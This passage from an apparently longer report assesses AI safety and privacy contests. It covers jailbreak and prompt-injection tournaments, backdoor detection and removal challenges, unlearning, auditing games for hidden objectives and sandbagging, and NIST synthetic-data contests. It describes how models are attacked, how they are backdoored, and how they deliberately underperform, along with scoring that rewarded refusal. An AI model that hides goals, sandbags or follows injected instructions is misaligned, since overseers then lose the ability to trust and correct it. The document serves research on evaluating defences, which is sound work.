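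A newer Gray Swan benchmark allows the same number of attacks on each model. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, 15 attacks were enough to compromise Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 percent of the time. Fixing the number of attacks makes the effort spent on each model more equal than in an open contest, but 15 may be too few to show what a persistent attacker could do.

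### Tournaments between attackers and defenders

In a two-sided tournament, some teams build defences and others attack them. NeurIPS, then called NIPS, hosted an early one in 2017. Attacking teams wrote programs that changed images slightly to fool image classifiers, defending teams built classifiers meant to resist, and the organisers ran the attacks against the defences. SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, held a capture-the-flag contest in 2024. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, participants could submit both attacks and defences, and the defences had to stop a language model from revealing a secret in its instructions. The contest produced about 137,000 attacks.

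In the Amazon Nova AI Challenge of 2025, the organisers decided who attacked whom. Five university teams built automated attackers and five others built safe programming assistants (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025, *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*). In each tournament, every attacker held 200 conversations with every defender, for a total of 5,000 conversations across 25 match-ups. An attacker scored if the assistant produced vulnerable code or helped with a cyberattack. All defenders faced the same attackers equally often, so no defender could rank well just because attackers had ignored it.

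The defenders also started from the same model, which Amazon had built for the contest. They could train it further and add filters, but any extra models could have no more than 800 million parameters in total, a tenth the size of the main model. Each reply had to arrive within 45 seconds. Because the defenders shared a starting model and these limits, the results are much better evidence about the defences than results from a contest between different companies' models would be.

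The attackers had some opportunity to adapt. From the second tournament onwards, they could hold 200 unscored conversations with each defender. Their programs could learn from these, but the teams couldn't change or retrain them by hand before the scored round. Amazon shuffled the teams' identities in each tournament, which encouraged methods that worked against several opponents. Both sides could revise their systems between tournaments.

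Amazon tested the assistants on hidden ordinary tasks so that defenders couldn't win by refusing every request, and it cut the score of any defender whose assistant had become less useful than the original model. Sahai and colleagues describe the reduction as aggressive. Suppose an organiser used a simpler rule and multiplied the share of attacks stopped by the share of usefulness kept. An assistant that stops 99 percent of attacks but keeps only 70 percent of its usefulness would score 69, and would lose to one that stops 85 percent and keeps 95 percent, which would score 81. The combined score doesn't show this trade-off, so an organiser should publish both parts. A bank might prefer the first assistant if each successful attack would be very expensive.

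Amazon applied a similar rule to attackers, reducing a team's score if its successful attacks were too much alike. Otherwise, a team could find one weakness and exploit it 200 times. The rule encouraged attackers to find more weaknesses, but the adjusted score no longer shows how often a defence fails, since someone who wants to steal data has no reason to vary an attack that works.

The judging also favoured refusal. Human experts found it slow and difficult to decide whether each piece of code was malicious, so they judged the attacker's intent instead. An assistant lost the conversation if it answered a malicious request with any code, even harmless code. This rule made judging more consistent, but it could rank a cautious assistant above one that was equally safe and more helpful.

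In one tournament, each defender faced 1,000 conversations, but these came from only five attacking programs. If all five missed a weakness, more conversations from them would probably not have revealed it. The attackers also couldn't inspect the model itself, so the results may not apply to a model that anyone can download.

### When the result is only a lower bound

As in the privacy contests, a better attacker might succeed where the entrants failed, so the result is only a lower bound on what the best attacker could do with the same access.

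Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound because their participants had more help than most real attackers. Participants could see the conversation, knew which action they had to cause, and could place text where the agent was certain to read it. Someone without these advantages would probably succeed less often, but a much better attacker who had them could succeed more often. The rates can therefore be too high for ordinary attacks and too low for the most dangerous ones.

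OpenAI later reported training such an attacker, GPT-Red, to find prompt injections and testing it on a copy of this contest with GPT-5.1 as the target, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of the scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human attackers. These are OpenAI's own figures, and a fair comparison would need equal numbers of attempts, but they suggest that the human participants had missed many weaknesses. People had done better than the automated search in the contest that Nasr and colleagues held in 2025, so organisers have good reason to use both.

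If 3,000 independent attempts on a defence all fail, the success rate for attempts of the same kind is below 0.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This limit does not apply to new kinds of attack. An organiser can learn more from the failures by also giving the same attackers an undefended copy of the model. If they break the copy easily but fail against the defended version, the defence has probably stopped them. Attackers who fail against both may be weak or have an unusually hard task.

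Reviewers can check some defences in the code, much as NIST's experts checked privacy proofs, instead of relying only on a record of failed attacks. For example, if an agent fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside material, that material can't add an action, provided the code works as intended. Attackers would still be useful for finding bugs and for testing whether outside material can change the details of a permitted action, such as the recipient of an email.

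## Contests with a planted answer for safety methods

Some safety methods are meant to find or remove something in a model, such as a backdoor, a memorised document or a hidden aim. Ordinary models are poor tests of these methods because nobody knows what the models contain. If a method finds no backdoor, the model may not have one, or the method may have missed it.

An organiser can get around this by planting the fault. For example, it can train 1,000 models, put a backdoor in half of them, and give entrants all the models but not the planted answer, which is the list of models with backdoors.

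In a detection task, entrants try to tell the affected models from the clean ones by giving each a number for how suspicious it looks. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher number than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 50 percent. In a recovery task, entrants try to identify what the organiser planted, such as the trigger that activates a backdoor, and are scored on how closely their answer matches it. In a removal task, entrants try to repair the model. The organiser checks both whether the fault is gone and how well the model still does its ordinary work, because wiping the model would also remove the fault.

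### Finding backdoors

The Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS 2022 tested detection and recovery separately ("trojan" is another name for a backdoor). Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues trained thousands of small image classifiers for it (*The Trojan Detection Challenge*, 2023).

| Task | Measure | Winner | Best standard method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the network have a backdoor? | AUROC | 99.98% | 73.7% |
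| Which answer does the backdoor cause? | Accuracy | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Which part of the image is the trigger? | Overlap | 28.4% | 6.6% |
| Final round: backdoors planted with an entrant's method | AUROC | 100% | 60.3% |

The detection test had 500 clean and 500 backdoored networks, which make 250,000 pairs of one clean and one backdoored network. The winner rated the clean network as more suspicious in only about 50 of those pairs. Locating the trigger was much harder. The overlap score is the area shared by the guess and the true trigger, divided by the total area they cover. A guess of the right size scores 28 percent if it covers about 44 percent of the trigger.

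In another task, entrants planted backdoors designed to escape detection. All three of the organisers' detectors scored 49 percent or less on the best entry, no better than guessing. For the final round, the organisers used the runner-up's method to plant backdoors in 500 new networks and mixed them with 500 clean ones. Two teams told the two kinds apart perfectly, and one of those teams had won the backdoor-hiding task. The standard detectors' failure was therefore poor evidence that nobody could find these backdoors.

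The 2023 contest used language models and focused on recovering the triggers that activate backdoors. The organisers planted 1,000 backdoors in one model, with ten triggers for each of 100 outputs. Entrants received all the outputs and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. Half of the score, called recall, measured how closely their guesses resembled the planted triggers. The other half measured how well the guesses made the model produce the right outputs.

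*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, by the entrants Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), reports that the best methods had a recall of only about 0.16 out of 1. Another entrant's account, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), reports that randomly chosen sentences had a recall of 0.14, because short phrases sometimes match by chance. That entrant's best run had a recall of 0.167 but scored 0.987 on producing the outputs. Entrants could easily find text that produced the outputs, but it was rarely the text that the organisers had planted.

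The planted answer was therefore not the only correct one. Any working input shows that a model can be made to produce a harmful output, but identifying the attacker's trigger requires the exact text. A working input may also exist for a clean model, so finding one doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. Averaging the two scores hid the difference between finding a working input and recovering the trigger, since an entry could score about 0.57 while recovering triggers no better than chance. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a similar recovery task that the European Space Agency later set for forecasting models.

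### Removing backdoors planted by undisclosed methods

The Anti-BAD contest, part of the SaTML conference in 2026, tested methods for removing backdoors from models. According to the contest's *Call for Participation*, the organisers poisoned each model with a different, undisclosed method. Entrants had no access to the training data or to a clean copy of the model. The contest had six tasks in text generation, classification and multilingual classification, and its *Starter Kit* lists three backdoored models for each task. The organisers released new models for the final test in February 2026, and nine teams took part.

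The scores below come from the results page of the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026). Each score is an average over the two tasks of the same kind. The clean reference is a model that the organisers trained without a backdoor. The baseline averages the weights of the three backdoored models.

| | Overall | Generation | Classification | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner (AIST_ICT) | 90.98 | 91.6 | 95.7 | 85.6 |
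| Runner-up (UNIST) | 87.07 | 92.0 | 87.5 | 81.7 |
| Clean reference | 87.45 | 88.4 | 90.0 | 84.0 |
| Baseline | 81.15 | 92.0 | 75.5 | 76.0 |

The same three teams led, in the same order, in the development phase and on the new models, which suggests that they had not merely fitted their methods to the development models. But the winner can't have been freer of backdoors than a clean model, so any advantage over one probably came from doing the ordinary tasks better. Entrants submitted answers rather than repaired models, so a team could gain points by improving the answers in ways unrelated to the backdoor. According to the Anti-BAD Challenge's *Competition Rules*, the organisers limited this by requiring the top three teams to submit their code.

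The baseline matched the runner-up on generation and beat the winner. Averaging three models probably works because each has a different backdoor, which the other two dilute. Someone who has downloaded a single suspicious model can't do this, so by supplying three for each task, the organisers may have made removal easier than it would be in practice.

The Anti-BAD Challenge's organizers also described the score in two ways. *Tasks and Application Scenarios* subtracts the attack success rate from the share of ordinary tasks done correctly, while the results page uses the geometric mean of usefulness and protection. The choice can change who wins. If entry A does 99 percent of ordinary tasks correctly and stops 71 percent of attacks, and entry B does 84 percent correctly and stops 85 percent, A wins by subtraction, 70 to 69, but B wins by the geometric mean, 84.5 to 83.8.

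### Removing training data

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of some training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. A company might need it when users ask for their data to be deleted. A contest organiser can retrain the model without a person's photograph to see what it would have been like, even though nobody can list everything the photograph changed.

*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 NeurIPS contest that drew 1,121 teams. Their programs had to remove the influence of some people's photographs from a model that guessed ages from faces, in about a fifth of the time retraining would take.

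Because training is partly random, the organisers compared 512 unlearned models with 512 retrained ones. For each deleted photograph, they measured how confident every model was in the correct answer, and tried many simple rules for telling the two groups apart. Let FPR be the share of unlearned models that a rule mistakes for retrained ones, and FNR the share of retrained models that it mistakes for unlearned ones. The rule then gives the estimate

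ε = max( ln((1 − δ − FPR) / FNR), ln((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR) )

This ε works as in differential privacy, except that it limits the difference between an unlearned model and a retrained one. For each photograph, the organisers used the rule that gave the highest ε. If that rule has an FPR of 10 percent and an FNR of 40 percent, and δ is small enough to ignore, ε is about 1.8. A photograph earned full points for an ε below 0.5, and the points halved with each further step of 0.5, so an ε of 1.8 would earn an eighth of the points. The organisers reduced a team's total if its models were less accurate than the retrained ones.

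After the contest, Triantafillou and colleagues tested seven of the top eight entries more thoroughly and could not reproduce the other. Several beat the best published methods. The ranking was stable under most versions of the test, but the contest had used the version that needed the least computation, which gave one team too low a score because it started every run from the same original model. On a second dataset, of handwritten characters, only some of the entries still beat the published methods after light tuning. Triantafillou and colleagues also point out that entrants had developed their methods for this score, while the inventors of the published methods may have had other aims.

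Retraining hundreds of models is practical for a small age predictor but not for a large language model. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) therefore planted the data to be forgotten in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*. They trained two language models to memorise 1,387 short documents, which included invented stories, invented biographies with fake personal details, and real biographies from Wikipedia. Invented documents make a cleaner test because a model can't learn them from other sources, whereas it may know the plot of a famous novel from reviews.

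Entrants had to make the models forget half of the documents and remember the rest. They submitted programs, which the organisers ran on documents the entrants had never seen. If the organisers had released those documents, a team could have trained a fresh model on only the ones to be remembered. The final score averaged three results: how well the model forgot and remembered the right documents, how well it resisted membership inference, and how many questions it answered correctly on a general knowledge test.

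| Team (larger model) | Forgetting and remembering | Membership inference | General knowledge | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |

ZJUKLAB's model no longer repeated the documents and seemed to have forgotten almost everything it should. But its membership inference score of 0.048 corresponds to an attack that could still tell forgotten biographies from unfamiliar ones about 98 percent of the time. SHA256 would have won if the organisers had not set a minimum for general knowledge.

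The organisers counted the best of up to five programs from each team, so the winning scores are probably a little too high. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) argues that membership inference and text similarity are not enough to show that unlearning has worked. The organisers had no retrained model for comparison, so they could check only for the traces they had thought to measure.

### Searching for a planted objective

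A hidden objective is harder to score than a trigger, because an entrant has to describe the model's goal. In 2025 Anthropic ran an auditing game in which several teams with different access to one model searched it for an objective the company had planted. A later paper, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), is about models that deliberately do worse on a test than they could.

In such a game, one success shows that a team with a certain kind of access can find a certain objective, but it takes many more teams to show that they succeeded because of that access. Suppose two teams can inspect a model's internals, two can only talk to it, and only the first two find the objective. If access didn't matter, this split would still happen by chance one time in six. With five teams in each group, an equally clean split would happen by chance one time in 252.

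Even a large number of teams could not make up for having only one model. Its objective might happen to be easy to find in the training data or easy to draw out in conversation, which would favour teams with that kind of access. An organiser could plant different objectives in several models and rotate the teams so that each works with every kind of access. The organiser should also include models with no planted objective, to measure how often teams report one that isn't there.

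### Are planted faults too easy to find?

The main objection to these contests is that a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises on its own. The organiser usually plants the fault through a short period of extra training, which may leave traces that a gradually acquired fault would not. Entrants may learn to recognise those traces instead of the fault.

Detectors in the 2022 contest could easily have learned the organisers' procedure, because entrants received 1,000 labelled networks made in the same way as the test networks. Entrants achieved near-perfect detection but were poor at locating triggers. We would expect this result if the detectors had learned the procedure, though finding a trigger may simply be a harder task.

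TrojAI, a longer American programme that the intelligence research agency IARPA announced in 2019, ran into similar limits. Teams built backdoor detectors, and NIST tested them on models withheld from the teams. The programme's *Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) says that techniques that worked on image models often failed on language models and took significant work to adapt. It also describes complete removal of a backdoor as an unsolved problem.

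Organisers can respond by using many planting methods and keeping them secret, as Anti-BAD did, so that entrants can't prepare for a particular one. They can also have someone else do the planting, as in the final round of 2022, where detectors succeeded against backdoors made with another team's method. That result is encouraging, but the networks only had to recognise handwritten digits. Neither approach shows whether methods that find deliberate faults can also find accidental ones.

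TrojAI provides some evidence that methods developed to find planted flaws can also find natural ones. Its teams found that models develop "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts, such as always associating cows with grass, and that an attacker could exploit these much like planted trojans. According to Reese and colleagues, some of the programme's methods can help find and fix such flaws. Natural trojans also complicate scoring, because a detector that flags a supposedly clean model may have found a real weakness that nobody planted.

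Contests also make faults far more common than they are likely to be in practice. Half of the test networks in the 2022 detection task had a backdoor, and so did every model that Anti-BAD's entrants had to repair. As with membership inference, false alarms matter more when faults are rare. If only one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 99 percent of backdoored models but wrongly flags 1 percent of clean ones, only 9 percent of the models it flags will have a backdoor.

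### Contests without a planted answer

Organisers can avoid the objection by testing methods on behaviour that models learned in ordinary training, but then they need another way to decide who is right.

In the 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task, entrants looked for the circuit behind a behaviour, meaning the small set of connections in a model that produces it. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025) tested each proposed circuit on private questions by interfering with the rest of the model. If the model still behaves the same way, the circuit contains the parts that matter.

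Only four teams took part, submitting ten methods. One score measured how well a circuit did the task, and another measured how closely it behaved like the full model. Different teams did best on the two scores, and Arad and colleagues conclude that there was "no clear winner". The results table has a column for InterpBench, which uses models built with a known circuit, but no entry has a score in it.

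A planted answer would have helped in the contest's other track, where a single team searched for the places in a model that represent a concept, such as the country a city is in. The team's methods outperformed existing ones on several tasks. But Arad and colleagues warn that very flexible methods can find almost any concept, even one the model doesn't use. If a method found a concept in a model known to lack it, the result would be a false alarm.

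The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, a NeurIPS 2026 competition, uses real faults that the organisers have confirmed. Its models come from teams in the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest to solve difficult mathematics problems. For each problem, entrants receive a model and must decide whether it solves the problem robustly or relies on a misleading pattern. The organisers identify the unreliable models by changing the problems and checking how the models' answers change. Entries close on October 25, 2026, and the workshop is on December 11, so there are no results yet.

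These faults are more realistic than planted ones, but the answers are less certain. A model counts as robust if it passes all the organisers' checks, so an entrant who correctly reports a fault that the checks missed would lose points. The development data also cover every type of model in the test, so a method might learn which models tend to be unreliable without learning anything about how they reason.

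### Comparing ways to train safer models

There may be no public contest yet that uses hidden tests to compare alignment training methods, which are ways to train a model to have the aims its developers intend. NeurIPS accepted 16 competitions for 2026, and none of their titles clearly describes such a contest, though the Steerability Challenge may touch on the subject. Amazon's Nova AI Challenge came close because its defenders all retrained the same model, but it measured resistance to attackers and usefulness rather than the model's aims. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* describes a contest that offered $100,000 for programs that use a network's weights to predict its average internal activity. Such programs might help people inspect a model, but they don't change how it behaves.

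An organiser could adapt SemEval's design to compare safety methods by planting a bad habit in an open model, running each team's training program with the same computing budget, and testing the resulting models in situations the teams had never seen. The hardest part would be telling whether a model has lost the habit or has only learned to suppress it in some situations.

For now, companies make such comparisons themselves. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of automated researchers (AI systems that do research) working on ten target failures. The study also included ideas from 28 human researchers for seven of the failures.

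A company can test methods on its own models, which it may not want to give to outsiders, and can pay for training runs that most contest entrants could not afford. But the company chooses which failures and tests to use and which results to publish. The human researchers also may not have tuned their own ideas the way contest entrants do.

Seven failures are also a small sample for comparing people with machines. If the two were equally good, a given side would still win at least six of the seven about 6 percent of the time.

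## What a ranking shows about techniques

A contest ranks entries, but most readers want to choose a technique. A hospital network about to adopt a winning generator should first check whether the winner's lead is larger than chance variation and whether another measure of accuracy would rank the entries in the same order. It should also ask whether the entry won because of its technique or because of the team that built it.

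### How large a lead has to be

Suppose an organiser runs two entries n times each, and each entry's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of s. Chance alone will produce some difference between the two average scores, even if the entries are equally good. The typical size of that difference, called its standard error, is

s·√(2/n)

In the last match of NIST's 2018–2019 contest, the winner scored 902,307 and the runner-up 870,097, a gap of 32,210 points. If s, the standard deviation of a program's score between runs, was 5,000 and each program ran five times, the standard error of the gap would be about 3,160. The gap is about ten times as large, so lucky runs almost certainly don't explain it. The 5,000 is only an illustration, but s would have to be about 25,000 for the gap to equal only two standard errors, the point at which researchers usually begin to doubt a difference.

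Repeated runs on the same data measure only the randomness in the generator, not how much an entry's score varies between datasets. The final of that match used only two datasets, Arizona and Vermont. Running every program 1,000 times would have ranked the programs very precisely on those two states but given hardly any more information about how they would rank on a third state.

### The Temporal Map Challenge

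NIST's next contest shows how much the choice of dataset can matter. The contest ran from October 2020 to June 2021 and drew more than 70 different algorithms, according to NIST's *2020 Differential Privacy Temporal Map Challenge*. Teams again developed generators on public data and submitted programs that the organisers ran on hidden data.

| Round | Data | For development | For the final |
|---|---|---|---|
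| 1 | Baltimore emergency calls | 2019 | 2016 and 2020 |
| 2 | American Community Survey, a large census survey | Illinois and Ohio | New York and Pennsylvania; Georgia and the Carolinas |
| 3 | Chicago taxi trips | 2019 | 2016 and 2020 |

In this contest, one person could have many records. The survey data had up to seven records per person, one for each year. The organisers created these sets by linking the records of similar people. The taxi data had up to 200 trips per taxi in a week. Removing one taxi could change a count by 200, so at ε = 1 the count would need Laplace noise with a scale of 200 instead of 1. Some teams kept a random sample of each taxi's trips, such as 50, or gave each trip less weight. Others counted types of taxi instead of trips, because one taxi changes such a count by only 1.

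The scoring also measured accuracy separately in each area and averaged the results, so a team couldn't do well by imitating only the busiest neighbourhoods. DrivenData's *Meet the Winners of the Differential Privacy Temporal Map Challenge* reports that eight teams qualified for final scoring in the taxi round and six passed the privacy check. N-CRiPT, a team from the National University of Singapore and the Chinese company Alibaba, won both the survey round and the taxi round. Minutemen, a team from the University of Massachusetts that included Ryan McKenna, the 2019 winner, came third in the survey round and second in the taxi round.

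*SDNist* (Lothe, Task and colleagues, 2022) gives these two teams' results on the taxi data at ε = 10. Each score is the average of four runs on one of the round's accuracy measures, out of a maximum of 1,000.

| Team | 2016 data | 2020 data |
|---|---|---|
| Minutemen | 556 | 491 |
| N-CRiPT | 456 | 700 |

Minutemen led N-CRiPT by 100 points on the 2016 data but trailed by 209 on the 2020 data. Both gaps are far larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 5 points or less for each team. N-CRiPT's average lead across the two datasets was about 55 points, but the standard error estimated from them is about 155, so they are too few to show which program would do better on a third year of taxi trips.

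More runs can't make up for too few datasets. If an entry's true score has a standard deviation of a between datasets, and its runs on any one dataset have a standard deviation of b, the standard error of its average over d datasets with n runs on each is

√( a²/d + b²/(d·n) )

With a = 20, b = 2, two datasets and four runs on each, the standard error is 14.2 points. A hundred runs on each dataset would reduce it only to 14.1. Ten datasets with one run on each would reduce it to 6.4.

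The formula assumes that the organiser draws the datasets at random from those that users care about. NIST instead chose Vermont because it was very different from Colorado, and the pandemic made 2020 an unusual year for taxis. Choices like these make the test harder, but no formula can turn the results into a margin of error for all states or all years.

Arnold and Neunhoeffer (2020), in *Really Useful Synthetic Data*, propose a more thorough test for researchers who want to draw conclusions about a whole population. They would take ten samples from the population, train a generator ten times on each sample, and produce ten synthetic datasets from each trained generator. The resulting 1,000 datasets contain error from the original sampling, the training and the privacy noise, and the nested design makes it possible to separate the three. They acknowledge that even 1,000 datasets may not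 capture all the uncertainty.

### Other measures of accuracy

A lead that is larger than chance variation may still depend on how the organiser measured accuracy. Bowen and Snoke tested this by rescoring the synthetic datasets from NIST's first contest with measures the teams had not known about.

One approach is to mix the real and synthetic records and train a classifier to tell them apart. For each record i, the classifier estimates the probability p̂ᵢ that the record is synthetic. If N is the total number of records and c is the share that are synthetic, the score is

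pMSE = (1/N) Σ (p̂ᵢ − c)²

When half the records are synthetic, the score is 0 if the classifier can't tell them from the real ones and 0.25 if it identifies every record with certainty. Bowen and Snoke divided this score by the score that two samples of the same real data would typically get. They also calculated a simpler distance between the p̂ values of the real and synthetic records, which runs from 0 for no separation to 1 for complete separation.

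The next table shows this distance for match 2. The classifier was a logistic regression that included each column's separate effect but not combinations of columns.

| Team | Official place | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pfr | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPSyn | 2 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| PrivBayes | 3 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| RMcKenna | 4 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Gardn999 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

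The winner of the match, pfr, came last at every ε, while PrivBayes came first and Gardn999 rose from fifth to second. Bowen and Snoke explain that pfr designed its method entirely around the three-column tables that NIST's scoring used, and that PrivBayes seems to have learned mainly individual columns.

A dataset can have accurate three-column tables but inaccurate single columns, probably because NIST's program grouped dates into periods of about two months before comparing them. A generator could put the right number of calls in each period and still get the days and hours wrong. A classifier given the exact times could detect this, and one badly imitated column may be enough for a distance of 1. The result therefore doesn't mean that all of pfr's columns were poor.

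Bowen and Snoke also used decision trees, which can detect unusual combinations of columns. The distance was then between 0.97 and 1.00 for every team at every ε. The classifier could recognise nearly all the synthetic records, so this test provided almost no evidence about which generator was better.

In match 3, the lead of the official winner, RMcKenna, depended much less on the measure. RMcKenna did best on almost every test of single columns and of combinations. But the order changed when Bowen and Snoke fitted two regression models, based on an earlier study of the 1940 census, to the real and the synthetic data. They compared the confidence intervals, the ranges of plausible values for each estimated effect. At ε = 8, the intervals from the data of Gardn999, officially fourth, overlapped with those from the real data by an average of 83 percent in one model and 71 percent in the other.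 RMcKenna's overlapped by 67 and 58 percent.

Bowen and Snoke think general methods work better for analyses that weren't announced in advance. RMcKenna and DPSyn used more of their privacy budget on the table of sex, city and wages, which NIST scored, while Gardn999 looked for correlated columns throughout the data. This explanation is plausible, but two regression models are a small test of it. No team did best on them at every ε, and Bowen and Snoke found that a few poor synthetic datasets could strongly affect the results.

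A new measure can also have faults. An earlier version of the pMSE ratio estimated the typical score for good data partly from the synthetic datasets. When ε was small, these datasets differed so much from one another that the estimate rose, and noisier data could appear more accurate. Bowen and Snoke avoided this by estimating the typical score from the real data alone. They recommend using several measures to choose a generator.

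### When two methods change places

Averaging scores across several measures or values of ε can hide that two methods are good at different things. Part of a generator's error often shrinks as ε grows, because the program adds less noise, and part remains because the program simplifies the data. If method A has an error of 10 + 2/ε percent and method B has an error of 4 + 8/ε percent, A has the lower error when ε is below 1 and B does when ε is above 1.

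| ε | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 20% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 11% | 8% |
| 10 | 10.2% | 4.8% |

A is better than B below ε = 1 and worse above it. If an organiser averages the errors at ε = 0.5, 1 and 2, A wins with 12.3 percent to B's 13.3 percent. If the organiser instead averages the errors at 1, 2 and 10, B wins with 8.3 percent to A's 11.1 percent. Neither average would help a hospital that has already chosen ε = 0.5 or ε = 10.

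In NIST's match 2, ε ranged from 0.01 to 1, and most teams' scores hardly changed between the lowest and highest values. The results couldn't show which methods would become accurate at a larger ε, so Bowen and Snoke ask future organisers to test a wider range. They also warn that a method may have an inherent flaw if its accuracy doesn't approach the maximum as ε grows.

In the taxi round of the Temporal Map Challenge, the team GooseDP scored 251 on the 2016 data and 382 on the 2020 data at both ε = 1 and ε = 10. The team built its synthetic taxis largely from typical profiles found in the public data. Most of its error probably came from those profiles, so adding less noise at ε = 10 didn't improve its scores.

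In the survey round, the methods did change rank. The rankings are based on each method's average over the two sequestered datasets, calculated from the scores in Lothe and colleagues.

| Team | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-CRiPT | 794 | 858 | 897 | 850 |
| Duke | 806 | 842 | 886 | 845 |
| Minutemen | 805 | 830 | 877 | 837 |
| DPSyn | 814 | 831 | 835 | 827 |
| Jim King | 793 | 802 | 843 | 813 |

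N-CRiPT won the round but was fourth at ε = 0.1, where DPSyn was first. DPSyn was last at ε = 10. This may be because, according to its description of its entry, DPSyn used its whole privacy budget at ε = 0.1 to estimate how many people to generate for each area and year, then drew that many records from the public data. This avoided a lot of noise when ε was small, but a team with a larger budget could learn more from the sequestered data. An agency that wants strong privacy should therefore use the first column of scores rather than the official ranking.

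### Privacy noise and sampling error

A ranking compares entries only with one another, so even the winner may be too inaccurate to use. Christine Task, the contest's technical lead, instead compared the entries with a method statistical agencies often use to protect privacy, which is to publish only a random sample of real records. The American Community Survey, for example, releases 40 percent of its records. In *Challenge Results, Victory vs. Sampling Error, Demo 11/8*, Task (2021) announced that contestants had "outperformed sampling error", the error that comes from using only a sample. She had hoped to see this since the first contest began in 2018.

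She argues that this shouldn't be surprising, because publishing a 40 percent sample discards 60 percent of the data, whereas differential privacy requires only enough randomness to hide one person's contribution. A sample of real records also gives no formal protection to the people in it.

Suppose an agency wants to publish the number of people in a group. If it keeps each record with a probability of 40 percent and multiplies the resulting count by 2.5, the standard deviation of the error is √(1.5K) for a group of K people. This is about 55 for a group of 2,000 and about 9 for a group of 50.

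If the agency instead uses the full data and divides a budget of ε = 10 equally among 100 tables, with one record per person, Laplace noise gives each count an error with a standard deviation of about 14, whatever the size of the group. The noisy count is more accurate than the sample for the group of 2,000 but less accurate for the group of 50. The two methods are equally accurate for a group of about 133 people. At ε = 1, the noise is ten times as large, and that group size rises to about 13,300. Generators can do better by choosing their tables well.

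Task's claim is based on the taxi round at ε = 10, a weak privacy guarantee. DrivenData reports that one top team on each of the two datasets beat a 40 percent sample of taxis, which suggests that no team did so on both.

The claim also depends on the measure. The taxi round's total score gave equal weight to three measures, which compared the features of trips in each area, the connections between pickup and drop-off areas, and the working patterns of individual taxis. Lothe and colleagues report results for samples only on the first measure. A 10 percent sample scored 721 on the 2016 data and 703 on the 2020 data, while the best synthetic datasets at ε = 10 scored 556 and 700. If these figures are comparable with the contest's own, the synthetic datasets' victory must have come from the other two measures.

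On the survey data, the best entry at ε = 10 scored 893 and 901, better than a 10 percent sample (831 and 839) but worse than a 50 percent sample (940 and 944). If sampling error changed with sample size as it normally does, a 40 percent sample would have scored about 930. The contest therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Task's, that some private generators can beat a sample of real records on some data and some measures at a large ε.

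### One team's entry or a weak technique?

UCLANESL's generative adversarial network (GAN) scored low in match 3 of NIST's first contest, and Bowen and Snoke concluded from this that GANs were much less accurate than simpler methods. But it was the only GAN in the match, so its low score could be due to the technique, the team's version of it, or both.

A single entry can be misleading. PrivBayes finished behind even the GAN in match 1 but came third in the next two matches. UCLANESL skipped match 2, so it had less chance to learn from competing.

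Bowen and Snoke suspect that UCLANESL's program shrank large updates to the network too much and used up its privacy budget before the network had learned the data well. Better settings might have made training more efficient. But any GAN trained this way uses up privacy budget as it learns, so the problem also suggests a weakness in the technique.

Later evidence weighs against GANs for private tables but isn't decisive. None of the five winning teams in the survey round or the five in the taxi round described using one. The six versions of PATE-GAN that failed to match the accuracy its inventors reported are also stronger evidence about that type of GAN than one contest entry could be.

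However, the absence of GANs among later winners doesn't show that many teams tried them and failed. Entrants knew the 2019 results and had good reason to build on the winning methods. Researchers had also mostly developed private GANs for other purposes. Arnold and Neunhoeffer point out that existing studies judged them by how realistic their images looked or how useful their data were for training prediction models. Neither test requires accurate counts for every neighbourhood.

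Two entries that use the same technique can get very different scores. Bowen and Snoke describe DPSyn and Gardn999 as having almost the same core approach, except that DPSyn did more work before and after adding the noise. In match 3, DPSyn outscored Gardn999 by 101,295 points, about three times the gap between DPSyn and the winner, which used a graphical model.

The survey round allows a rough comparison between the leading techniques, because two teams used each one. Lipstein reports in *Meet the Winners of the Differential Privacy Temporal Map Challenge* that N-CRiPT and Minutemen both used graphical models. At large ε, Duke and DPSyn both added noise to a set of marginals, then adjusted records drawn from public data to fit them.

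| Technique | Scores at ε = 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical models | 897 and 877 | 887 |
| Marginals with public records | 886 and 835 | 860 |

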